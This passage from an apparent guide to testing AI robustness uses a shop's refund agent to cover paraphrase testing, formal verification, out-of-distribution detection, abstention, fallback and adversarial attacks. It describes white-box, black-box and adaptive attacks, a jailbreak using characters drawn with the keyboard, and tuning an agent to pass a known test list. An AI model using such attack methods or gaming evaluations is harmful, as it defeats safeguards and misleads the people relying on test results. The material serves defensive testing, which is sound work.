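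Some answers would have changed even if the messages hadn't, because the agent can respond differently to identical requests. Running the original messages a second time shows how many answers change for this reason. This variation widens the interval but doesn't bias the comparison, as long as the tester keeps all 400 cases.

Testers often alter only the requests that the agent first got right, which biases the comparison. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of success on every request will get about 360 of 400 right. If the tester reruns those 360 unaltered, the agent will get about 36 wrong. A tester who had paraphrased them first would blame the paraphrasing for this 10-point fall, even though it was due to chance.

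Paraphrases that change the original meaning can also change the test result. Suppose staff recheck all 400 pairs and find five such paraphrases, all among the 30 new failures. Without those five pairs, the fall is 4.8 points and the interval runs from 2.1 to 7.5, so the result changes from a fail to inconclusive.

Testing six changes makes it harder to pass overall. If a good agent has a 90 per cent chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it has only a 53 per cent chance of passing all six. The shop can improve a good agent's chances by using more cases for each change, which is safer than loosening the limit.

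ISO/IEC's draft requires testing "meaningful combinations" of changes as well as each change alone. An agent might handle misspellings and a slow lookup separately but fail when it has to ask the customer to retype an order number while the lookup is failing. If each of the six changes can be absent, mild or strong, there are 729 combinations, and testing all 400 requests under each takes 291,600 runs. Testing only the 15 pairs of changes at one strength takes 6,000 runs, which is manageable if a script does the grading.

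### Why a ratio misleads

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing accuracy after a change by accuracy before it. The refund agent, whose accuracy falls from 96 to 90 per cent, scores 0.94. A rival agent that falls from 70 to 68 per cent scores higher, at 0.97, even though it would get 3,200 of 10,000 paraphrased requests wrong, compared with 1,000 for the refund agent.

Subtracting instead of dividing doesn't solve the problem, since the rival's loss of 2 points is within the 3-point limit. The separate requirement to get 95 per cent of the original requests right rules it out. The ratio is useful for studying a model's sensitivity because it shows how much of an agent's ability survives a change, but a buyer needs both success rates and both counts of changed answers.

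### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

The paired test is one of three kinds of method in the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, an overview by ISO/IEC (2021), separates them by the questions they answer:

- **Statistical methods** measure whether performance reaches a target on specified data. Here the tester asks how far the refund agent's success rate falls when the conditions change.
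- **Formal methods** use mathematics to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined set. The evaluator then asks whether the new conditions are still within that set.
- **Empirical methods** rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement. The shop might let the agent serve a small group of customers for a fortnight while experienced staff read the conversations.

Another tester who repeats a statistical test on the same data should get much the same answer. A trial that depends on staff opinions may not be as repeatable, but staff may notice something that isn't on the list. Part 1 expects evaluators to combine methods, because each covers only part of robustness. It also warns that tests are unlikely to include enough variation to guarantee anything.

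Part 2, on formal methods, became a standard in 2023. Part 3, on statistical methods, is the draft cited above. Voting on it has closed, but ISO/IEC still lists it as under development. The draft requires testers to set each threshold before the assessment, as the shop did, but lets them choose the value. As with TEVV-Athlon, a supplier's statement that it followed the standard means little unless the supplier also gives the thresholds.

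### What formal verification proves

ISO/IEC (2023) describes formal verification in three steps. Engineers write the network as a mathematical function, define the property they want, and run a tool that produces a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A typical property is that a picture labelled "car" keeps its label no matter how any one pixel changes.

Many tools work by calculating bounds. For example, a toy network might have one input, x, that can range from 4 to 8. It gives "scratched" a score of 2x − 1 and "undamaged" a score of x, and picks the higher. The score for "scratched" lies between 7 and 15, and the score for "undamaged" between 4 and 8. The lowest score for "scratched" (7) is below the highest for "undamaged" (8), so the bounds don't rule out a win for "undamaged" and the result is inconclusive.

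But those worst cases can't happen together, because x would have to be 4 and 8 at once. The tool can rule this out by splitting the range. When x is between 4 and 6, "scratched" scores at least 7 and "undamaged" at most 6. When x is between 6 and 8, "scratched" scores at least 11 and "undamaged" at most 8. "Scratched" scores higher in both halves, which proves that it wins for every value of x from 4 to 8, including those nobody tested.

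Splitting is also why large networks are difficult. If a tool has to split every piece of the problem in two 30 times over, it may end up with about a billion pieces.

Researchers test tools for verifying neural networks in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer, since a false proof is much worse than none. Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

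The networks in the competition ranged from about 100 parameters to about 138 million. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that a network learns. The largest network is an image classifier with about 150,000 input values, and 18 of the competition's 3,618 problems were about it. The organisers' choice to include a large network doesn't mean that a tool could prove anything useful about it.

Progress is slower on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The competition used two small ones that classify images, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. The tools had 100 seconds to prove that an image's label would stay the same if every colour value changed by up to 1/255, one step on the usual 256-level scale. Nobody would see such a change, and moderate fog alters a picture far more. The two networks label only about 60 and 62 per cent of unaltered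 images correctly, so a label proved stable may still be wrong.

Some problems in the competition cover changes that people would notice. In one set, a network generates an image of a vehicle from five numbers, one for its distance and four for the surroundings. The tools have to prove that a second network estimates the distance correctly when all five numbers vary within a small range. Varying these numbers is closer to changing the driving conditions, but the proof applies only to images that the first network can generate.

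Text is harder still because, as ISO/IEC notes, the number of valid English sentences is infinite. The competition includes a sentence classifier with 4,000 parameters and 30 input numbers, and a tool can prove that the classifier's label stays the same within a range of those numbers. The proof covers a paraphrase only if the software that turns sentences into numbers places it within that range. The competition attempts nothing close to a proof for a language model with billions of parameters that covers every reasonable way to ask for a refund.

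Even a valid proof may not exactly match how the system runs. Ladner and colleagues point out that many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In 2026, the organisers stopped accepting counterexamples with inputs slightly outside the permitted range, because under the old rule a proof and a counterexample to it could both count as correct. Rounding also varies between machines, so ISO/IEC's draft recommends retesting when a network moves to hardware with different numerical precision.

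### Guarantees for larger networks

Researchers can get guarantees for larger networks if they accept weaker guarantees or design the networks for this purpose. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called NNV with an additional method that works better on large networks but provides only probabilistic guarantees. *Randomised smoothing*, which adds noise to an input many times and averages the predictions, also provides a probabilistic guarantee.

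In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) designed image classifiers with one to two billion parameters and deterministic guarantees of robustness. Their method limits the network's *Lipschitz constant*, K, which is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. If the winning label leads by a margin m, no change to the input smaller than m/K can overturn it. For example, with a margin of 0.8 and K = 1, no change smaller than 0.8 can alter the label.

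This formula guarantees little for an ordinary network, because the known limit on K is the product of the limits for its layers. With twenty layers that each have a limit of 1.5, the product is about 3,325, and the guaranteed distance is almost zero. Hu and colleagues build each layer to have a limit of 1, which keeps the product at 1. At a distance of 1, they improved on earlier networks of this type by up to 8 per cent in the share of ImageNet pictures that a network labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly.

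A distance of 1 is small for a photograph. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every input value. If an image has 150,000 values between 0 and 1, a change of size 1 spread evenly alters each value by about 0.0026, which is less than one step on the 256-level scale used for most digital images. The method now handles very large networks, but the guarantee still covers only tiny changes, and a shop can't apply it to a model that somebody else built differently.

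Evidence about how the refund agent handles paraphrases therefore has to be statistical. The shop can reserve formal methods for ordinary software, such as the code that enforces the £100 limit.

### Old benchmarks and current models

Before 2025, most research on robustness to accidental changes used fixed sets of altered images. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published the best known, ImageNet-C, in 2019. It contains photographs altered by 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion, at five strengths each. Other benchmarks used real changes in the source of the data, which researchers call *distribution shift*. WILDS (2021), for example, includes tissue images from a hospital that supplied none of the training images.

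These benchmarks established the method of testing each change at several strengths, but their scores for older networks don't reliably predict how current ones will perform. Developers now train vision models on huge collections of web pictures, in which fog, snow and blur are common. A high score on ImageNet-C may mean only that the model was trained on similar damage. If the shop buys a current vision model, it should test the model on its own pairs of photographs, showing the same scratched furniture in good and bad light.

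Current language models handle some changes well and others badly, and which changes cause trouble differs between models. In Rabanser and colleagues' airline tests, for example, GPT-5.5 had trouble with new data formats, which testing only with paraphrases would have missed.

### Passing the list and failing in use

If developers know which changes a tester will make, they can train the system on those changes without making it robust to others. Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed this with images in *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Networks trained on one type of distortion beat people at recognising pictures with that distortion, but did very badly with other types. Even training on one kind of random speckle didn't help with another.

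The refund agent's supplier could do much the same by adding the line "A comma may be a decimal point" to the prompt. The agent would then read 27,00 correctly and pass the test. But a customer who writes "27.-", as some Swiss shops do, or "27 quid fifty" might still get the wrong refund.

The supplier hasn't necessarily cheated. The shop listed decimal commas because customers use them, and it wants an agent that can read them. But after six passes, the shop has learned only that the agent is robust to those six changes, and it would be wrong to conclude that the agent is robust in general.

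To detect whether the supplier has tuned the agent to the six listed changes, the shop has to keep some other types of change secret, because new messages with the same six changes won't reveal it. Suppose the agent loses 1 point on average under the listed changes and 7 points under four secret ones, such as voice-dictated messages and prices written in words. If the secret changes are no harsher than the listed ones, the gap suggests that the supplier has tuned the agent to the list. Once the supplier sees the results, those four are no longer secret and the shop needs new ones, which it can take from recent failures in service.

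A few secret changes can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. If the shop could draw four types of change at random from everything customers might do, and the agent passed them all, the shop could be 95 per cent confident only that at least 47 per cent of such types were harmless, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. Raising the 47 per cent to 90 per cent would take 29 types without a failure. The shop can't draw types at random, though, because nobody has a list of everything customers might do.

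## Testing responses to inputs the system was not built for

When a request falls outside what the refund agent was built to handle, the agent has to recognise this and then decline, ask a question or pass the request to a person, however well it could have answered. The shop requires at least 90 per cent of these requests to go to staff.

Ordinary sampling finds too few out-of-scope requests. If they make up 2 per cent of messages, a random sample of 400 contains about eight. If an agent hands over 95 per cent of these requests, the tester needs about 140 of them to show that its true rate is at least 90 per cent, by the formula from the reliability test. The tester has to either find them by reading about 7,000 old messages or write them.

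### Building the test set

| Kind of case | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | A customer asks whether consumer law entitles her to a refund that the policy refuses | Handover |
| Far-off input | A customer wants advice on a dispute with his landlord | Handover |
| Missing data | A refund request has no order number | A question to the customer |
| Corrupt data | The order record shows a price of −£27 | Handover |
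| Request beyond the agent's authority | A customer claims £300 and staff haven't approved it | Handover before any payment |

Claims above £100 are among the inputs the agent was built for, so the shop reports them separately from the 90 per cent figure. Each near miss also needs a matching case that the agent should handle itself, such as a customer asking what the policy says about the same kettle. These matching cases show whether the agent is handing over everything.

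An agent that writes "I'll pass this to a colleague" but never uses the handover tool has failed, so the tester should again grade from the logs.

Researchers have found easy ways to produce such cases. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, covering unknown answers, false premises, out-of-date information, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intentions. They made some of these by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems. The shop can do the same by deleting order numbers from real messages.

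In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made tasks impossible by removing the tools that three leading models had used in every successful run. Two people checked 283 of the 1,036 resulting tasks and confirmed that 94.7 per cent of those checked were impossible. An agent would have been right to carry on with the rest, so the labels need checking here too.

### Measuring detection

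A detector is any rule or model that scores how unusual a request looks. The shop picks a cut-off and sends requests that score above it to staff. The *detection rate* is the share of out-of-scope requests above the cut-off, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of in-scope requests above it. Testers can easily perfect either rate by letting the other get worse, so they fix one and report the other.

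Research papers often report *FPR@95*, which *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) defines as the share of outside inputs that a detector lets through when it correctly accepts 95 per cent of normal ones. The name is confusing for buyers because these "false positives" are outside inputs that the detector missed. With an FPR@95 of 60 per cent, a detector catches only 40 per cent of outside inputs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of normal ones.

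The *area under the curve*, or AUROC, summarises a detector's performance across all possible cut-offs. Like the discrimination score for confidence ratings, it is a probability, in this case the chance that a random outside input scores higher than a random normal one. Two detectors with the same area can differ greatly in use. Suppose one scores 90 per cent of outside requests above every normal request and the remaining 10 per cent below every normal request. A second detector scores every outside request above exactly 90 per cent of normal ones. Both have an area of 0.9. The first can catch 90 per cent of outside requests with no false alarms, but the second catches none until its cut-off is low enough to send a tenth of normal requests to staff.

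Testers can also plot the error rate against *coverage*, the share of requests that the agent answers itself. They only need to know whether each answer was right. Suppose the agent makes 40 errors when it answers all 1,000 requests, 18 when it answers the 900 it is most confident about, and 12 when it answers the top 800. The first 100 handovers prevent 22 errors, and the next 100 prevent only 6. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends comparing methods at the same coverage, because accuracy on the answered questions does not reflect how many the method declined.

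### Why most handovers can be false alarms

A detector that catches 95 per cent of out-of-scope requests with 5 per cent false alarms sounds excellent. In a month of 10,000 requests, 200 are out of scope and it catches 190 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the other 9,800, which is 490. Staff receive 680 handovers, and only 190 of them, or 28 per cent, are truly out of scope. In general, the share is

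bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

where b is the share of requests that are out of scope, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

If each handover takes six minutes, staff spend 68 hours a month on handovers, including 49 hours on requests that the agent should have handled. Each needless handover also counts as a minor failure, so a 5 per cent false alarm rate uses up the agent's whole allowance even if it makes no refund errors.

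A test with many out-of-scope cases hides how often a system's handovers would be false alarms in a service where such cases are rare. Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Helping Customers in Distress*, describe an agent at the bank NatWest that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. In tests built around trigger phrases, more than 90 per cent of its handovers were appropriate, and it made more than 90 per cent of the handovers it should have. If both figures were exactly 90 per cent and half the test conversations called for a handover, the agent would have wrongly handed over 10 per cent of the conversations that did not call for one. With the same error rates in a service where only 2 per cent of conversations call for a handover, about 16 per cent of its handovers would be appropriate.

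The shop can choose a cut-off by putting a price on each mistake. Here a needless handover costs £1.50 in staff time, and an out-of-scope request that the agent answers costs £20 on average:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Missed requests | Needless handovers | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 10% | 4 | 980 | £1,550 |
| 95% | 5% | 10 | 490 | £935 |
| 91% | 2.5% | 18 | 245 | £728 |
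| 83% | 1% | 34 | 98 | £827 |

The cheapest setting catches 91 per cent. If a missed request cost £100, the cheapest of the four would be the one that catches 95 per cent. If the detector's score is a well-calibrated probability, the shop does not need the table and should hand over any request whose probability of being out of scope exceeds 1.50/(1.50 + 20), or about 7 per cent.

Because 91 per cent is so close to the 90 per cent threshold, the shop would need about 3,500 out-of-scope cases to prove that the detector meets it. Ordinary software can reduce that number. Suppose half of the out-of-scope requests concern orders delivered abroad, which an address check catches without false alarms. If the detector still catches 91 per cent of the rest, the overall detection rate rises to 95.5 per cent without adding needless handovers, and about 115 test cases are enough.

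### Detection in classifiers

Suppose the shop uses a model that labels customers' photos "scratched" or "undamaged", and somebody sends a picture of a cat. The simplest detector uses the model's confidence. The model turns a raw score for each label into percentages that add up to 100. If "scratched" scores 4 and "undamaged" scores 1, "scratched" gets e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹), or 95 per cent. A cat with dark stripes could easily get this result, because the percentage only compares the two labels and doesn't measure whether either fits.

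*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this flaw has no easy fix. The study tested 14 image models trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object. Detectors based on confidence missed over 60 per cent of outside pictures on average, measured by FPR@95. They also mistook normal pictures for outside ones. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects, which makes a model unsure of the label, and the detectors separated these from outside pictures with an area under the curve of only about 0.6.

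Another kind of detector measures how far an input is from the training data. It compares the new picture's features, which are numbers computed inside the network, with those of the training pictures, and allows for how much each feature normally varies. If a feature averages 10 for scratched sofas with a standard deviation of 2, a picture with a value of 16 is three standard deviations away. This works only if the network has learned features that distinguish the new input from the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, and the detector scored 0.537, barely better than guessing.

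Engineers can also use examples of inputs the system was not built for to train a separate detector or add an "anything else" label. Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the normal classes and cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". The network correctly labeled bottles and cans "anything else", but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

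A related method trains the network to be unsure about outside examples. It improved detection on most benchmarks, but cut accuracy on altered versions of normal pictures by over 10 per cent. Anyone who improves a detector this way should therefore repeat its robustness tests.

Larger models trained on more varied pictures do better, but any detector using the features of the largest model in the study would still have an error of more than 5 per cent on a hard set. The criticism applies most clearly to networks that have learned only the labels they assign. A general vision model could first check whether the photo shows furniture, but the shop would have to test that check like any other detector.

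### Abstention in language models

A language model can *abstain* (decline to give a definite answer), ask for clarification, or check whether a source supports what it is about to write. To test source checking, a tester can remove the rule on returning coats from the policy and ask how long a customer has to return a coat. If the agent still gives a number of days, it made that number up.

Whether an agent recognises off-topic requests depends heavily on the model and on how the customer phrases the request. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, gave models 21 narrow jobs, such as helping bank customers, and sent them exam questions on unrelated subjects. They then had another model rewrite the questions to look like part of the job. These are some of the results in English:

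| Model | Valid requests accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

All four models now have successors, so the figures are a poor guide to what a shop would buy today. The finding about stricter instructions will probably stay relevant for longer. When Lei and colleagues added a reminder to follow the original instructions, Llama 3.3 refused 85 per cent of disguised questions and still accepted 98 per cent of valid requests. With the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 94 per cent of disguised questions, up from 37 per cent, but accepted only 57 per cent of valid requests, down from 97 per cent.

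Agents often fail to recognise that they lack the means to do a task. Cheng and colleagues told nine models to judge, before starting each task, whether it was possible. The models' average rates of wrongly continuing with impossible tasks ranged from 23.5 per cent (GPT-5.5) to 73.9 per cent. On the retail and airline tasks from τ-bench, the range was 25 to 99 per cent. Failed attempts also cost more money than stopping early, because they used 2.3 to 5 times as much text.

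Systems carried on with far fewer impossible tasks when one model planned and another carried out the plan. One Qwen model carried on with 57.8 per cent of them when working alone, but the figure fell to 2.6 per cent when it only planned and GPT-OSS-120B carried out the plan. Anyone testing this setup should also count the possible tasks that the planner stops.

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models abstain because they recognise that the right answer is missing or because they are cautious in general. They gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with an option to abstain, then replaced the right answer with a wrong one and asked again. ChatGPT Astra abstained 63 per cent of the time when the right answer was present and 74 per cent when it was missing. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra went from 0 to 1.5 per cent.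 Across the eight models, removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average.

The study counts every abstention as wrong if the right answer is available, which is a harsh way to score a model that lacks the knowledge to answer. No expert checked the questions. The design would still suit the shop well. If an agent hands over 60 per cent of requests with an order number and 65 per cent without one, it is cautious, but the missing number barely affects its decisions.

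Adding a cut-off to the shop's prompt, such as "answer only if you are at least 75 per cent sure", may do little to control this caution, because the wording of a prompt can affect abstention far more than the number. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested such cut-offs on 12 versions of small open models. At a stated cut-off of 75 per cent, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the cut-off from 50 to 90 per cent changed abstention by less than 1 percentage point.

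Larger models may follow the cut-off in the instruction better, but applying it in software is safer because raising it there can never increase the number of answers. The confidence scores must still be adjusted to the shop's own requests. When Moon adjusted them on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, the software cut-off did worse at 75 per cent than the simple instruction.

Letting a model decline to answer can be worthwhile even if its accuracy improves only modestly. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports a method in which a model questions itself before answering. In one test, GPT-5.5 answered every question and got 59 per cent right. With one version of the method, it answered 85 per cent and got 65 per cent of those right. Per 100 questions, that is about 11 fewer wrong answers and 4 fewer right ones.

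Studies disagree about whether extra reasoning helps. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models trained to reason abstained 24 per cent less, on average, than the models they were based on. The reasoning models often gave a firm answer even after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Cheng and colleagues found that reasoning made two mid-sized Qwen models about 15 points better at stopping and the largest one about 5 points worse. A system therefore needs retesting when its reasoning setting changes, as it does when its model or prompt changes.

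### Whether the test cases are too easy

Critics object that the "outside" inputs in benchmarks are often easier to spot than those that arrive in practice. For example, a benchmark might test a bank's assistant with an exam question, which few customers would send. For images, *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) argues that even the usual near-miss sets are too easy. It proposes harder ones in which normal and outside inputs overlap heavily, such as the same face with a different expression. It warns that a detector that passes the usual sets may not be safe where such overlap is likely.

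Some researchers grade test inputs by difficulty. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for finding objects in pictures, separates near, far and farther cases, which shows when a system scores well on the easy ones but poorly on the hard ones. But according to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the standard test sets for ImageNet are labelled near or far by how hard they are to detect, rather than by how similar they are to ImageNet.

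Testers can also make mistakes when building hard cases. One way to build them, suggested by *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), is to leave a class out of training and treat it as the outside data, but the tester has to leave it out completely. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a detector that scored 0.326 on a set of documents, far worse than guessing, because the "outside" class had been in the training data. When the network was retrained without that class, the score was 0.911. A very low score may therefore be the tester's fault. The paper also reports a check of 24 standard pairs of datasets and concludes that the usual way of building them doesn't cause this error, though the objection about easy cases still stands.

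The shop's best evidence comes from its own customers. The weekly sample of 200 conversations contains about four out-of-scope requests, including ones the agent failed to notice. Collecting 140 this way takes about 35 weeks. Until then, the shop can rely on written cases and report near misses separately from far-off ones.

### Safe fallback

Handing a decision to a person helps little if nobody is available to take it. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for a reply and added to the congestion. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet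 law, notes that some of the stopped cars blocked one another. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars.

The cars' caution had worked in smaller power cuts. It failed because the requests for help had a common cause and came at once. The same thing could happen to the shop. Two staff who need six minutes per handover can deal with 20 an hour, which is plenty for 680 a month. If the order database fails when 50 requests an hour are coming in, and the agent hands over all of them, 90 customers will be waiting after three hours. Staff use the same database, so they may not be able to help these customers anyway.

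The agent should therefore keep providing the services it still can. Without the database, it can explain the returns policy, record refund requests and tell customers when to expect a reply. If that handles 30 of the 50 requests, staff can keep up with the rest. The tester can check this by switching off the database and counting how many conversations still end with a correct answer or a recorded request.

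Detecting a mistake late does less harm when staff can reverse the action. If the shop holds each refund for a day before the money leaves, staff can cancel a mistaken one. The tester should cancel some held refunds and confirm that no money moves. Nobody can take back a disclosed address, so the agent needs to check a request for one before it replies.

The decision to hand over shouldn't depend entirely on the model. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service agent in which the model can propose a handover, but fixed rules determine whether it happens, based on a record of the conversation that includes how often the agent has asked for clarification. The shop could require the agent to hand over to a person after two unanswered questions. Staff also need a way to stop the agent. The TAID Working Group includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system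 as part of governability. The shop could have a switch that stops refunds but leaves order tracking running, and the tester should try it in the middle of a payment.

Finally, the tester should check that the person can take over, which requires access to the conversation and the order, permission to act and enough time. The tester can run an unannounced drill with 50 handovers in an hour to measure how long customers wait and how many get the right result. The tester can also slip 20 wrong refund proposals into the cases that staff review. If staff approve 12, they have caught only 40 per cent of the wrong proposals.

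## Testing against deliberately chosen worst-case inputs

Suppose the shop adds a model that judges photos of damaged goods, and a fraudster slightly alters a photo of a perfect sofa to try to make the model label it "scratched". If one in a million possible alterations produces the wrong label, a tester who tries 10,000 at random has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one (1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) and would need about 3 million trials for a 95 per cent chance. The fraudster can search for a harmful alteration directly and may find one at once.

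A toy model shows how. It multiplies each of the 150,000 numbers that make up the photo, all between 0 and 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. A total above zero means "scratched", and the perfect sofa scores −3. Changing every number by 1/255 alters the photo too little for anyone to see. If the changes go up and down at random, they nearly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.015. If every number with a positive weight goes up and every other number goes down, the total rises by 150,000 × 0.01/255, or 5.9, which brings the sofa's score to 2.9 and changes its label to "scratched".

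### The worst-case definition

A test for adversarial examples therefore asks about the worst permitted change instead of a typical one. Wang and colleagues give the usual definition. A model F is robust at an input x, up to a distance δ, if

‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ implies F(x′) = F(x)

for every altered input x′. The original label also has to be right.

The distance can be the largest change to any one number, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Testers can also permit other kinds of change, such as any rotation of up to 5 degrees.

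No useful classifier can meet this definition for every possible picture. Somewhere between a picture of a scratched sofa and one of an undamaged sofa, there must be a picture whose label would change with the smallest alteration. Wang and colleagues describe an approach from Leino and others that lets the model refuse to label pictures close to the boundary between two labels. Most benchmarks just report *attacked accuracy*, the share of test pictures that the model labels correctly even after the tester has searched for a change that would cause an error.

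There is no agreed measure of the distance between two texts. In the 2025 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, Hamin and others describe chatbots that withheld harmful information when a forbidden term was written as an ordinary word, but gave it when the term was drawn with keyboard characters. The two requests have the same meaning, though almost all their characters differ.

### Searching with and without inside knowledge

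A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. This attacker can calculate the *gradient*, which shows whether raising or lowering each number in the picture would push the model towards the wrong label, and by how much. Real networks are less regular than the toy model, so the attacker usually changes the picture slightly, recalculates the gradient and repeats, while keeping the total change within the permitted distance.

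A *black-box* attacker can only send inputs and look at the results. If the model returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores change. If it returns only labels, the attacker can still search along the boundary between labels. Hamin and others report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is close to the 500 attempts in the shop's threat model. *Grey-box* attackers know part of the system, such as the network's design but not its weights.

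An attacker can also train a substitute model, find adversarial examples that fool it, and send them to the shop's model. This often works because different models tend to make related mistakes. The shop therefore can't rely on keeping its model secret, and the tester should use white-box access even though a real attacker wouldn't have it.

White-box tests assume a more sophisticated attacker than most organizations will face. Hamin and others cite a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector for phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than mathematical searches. ID.me, an identity-checking service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, including people wearing masks or using pictures of someone else.

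The shop's fraudster could likewise send a photo of another person's broken sofa. The label "scratched" would be correct, so no test based on small changes to pictures would reveal the fraud.

### Why the tester has to know the defence

When a search finds no harmful change, either the model is robust or the search was poor. Some defences make it hard to tell which, because they leave the model's mistakes in place but distort the gradient so that it no longer points towards them. A tester who knows how the defence works can replace the part that distorts the gradient with a smoother approximation and search again. This is called an *adaptive attack*. According to Hamin and others, one team used adaptive attacks to get past 13 published defences, and researchers in an earlier study got past 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples.

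RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, tests each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which it says by definition can't be standardised, and ranks each model by its lowest known accuracy under attack.

The difference can reverse a conclusion. These are results from RobustBench for three defences that researchers added to existing models:

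| Added defence | Attacked accuracy of the original model | With the defence, AutoAttack only | With the defence, after further attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, on a 2021 model | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Under AutoAttack alone, each defence appeared to help. After the further attacks, each defended model did worse than the model it was built on. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because testers may not have attacked the original models as hard, but it gives no reason to adopt any of the three defences. The attack that worked on the neural ODE block was designed for the original model and then transferred.

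A tester can also check the search itself. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if the black-box search finds more errors, something is wrong with the white-box one. If running the search for longer keeps finding new errors, the original run stopped too early. The search has also failed if accuracy under attack stays above the level of guessing when the permitted change is large enough to turn the whole picture grey.

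The test report should give the permitted change, the attacker's knowledge, the amount of searching, and the results on the same pictures before and after the attack. It should also name the person who designed the adaptive attack. Hamin and others want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, but note that this is difficult and slow, which makes the tests less rigorous. It would be better for the shop to hire a tester who gains nothing if the defence survives.

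### Current results

The standard benchmarks are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The two CIFAR datasets contain small images in 10 and 100 categories. The CIFAR figures below come from the RobustBench leaderboard, and the ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of 186 defended models on that leaderboard.

| Benchmark | Largest change to any value | Model | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
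|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Undefended | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Top-ranked | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | Top-ranked | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Most robust under AutoAttack | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The undefended model classifies almost 95 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly and none of the attacked ones. The best defended model still loses about a fifth of its correct answers under attack. The ImageNet model uses MeanSparse and its figure comes from AutoAttack alone, so its true accuracy under attack is probably lower.

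Almost all the leading models use *adversarial training*, in which developers keep generating adversarial examples during training and add them to the data with the correct labels. In a 2018 paper, this method reached 44 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The top-ranked model, from 2024, used a much larger network and 300 million extra synthetic images. Bunzel notes that the leaderboard has no models newer than 2024, so its figures may understate what developers could achieve now.

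Even with more data and larger models, accuracy under attack cannot reach 100 per cent. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites research in which it levels off near 90 per cent on CIFAR-10, partly because some of the altered pictures also fool people. The original labels may no longer be correct for those pictures.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

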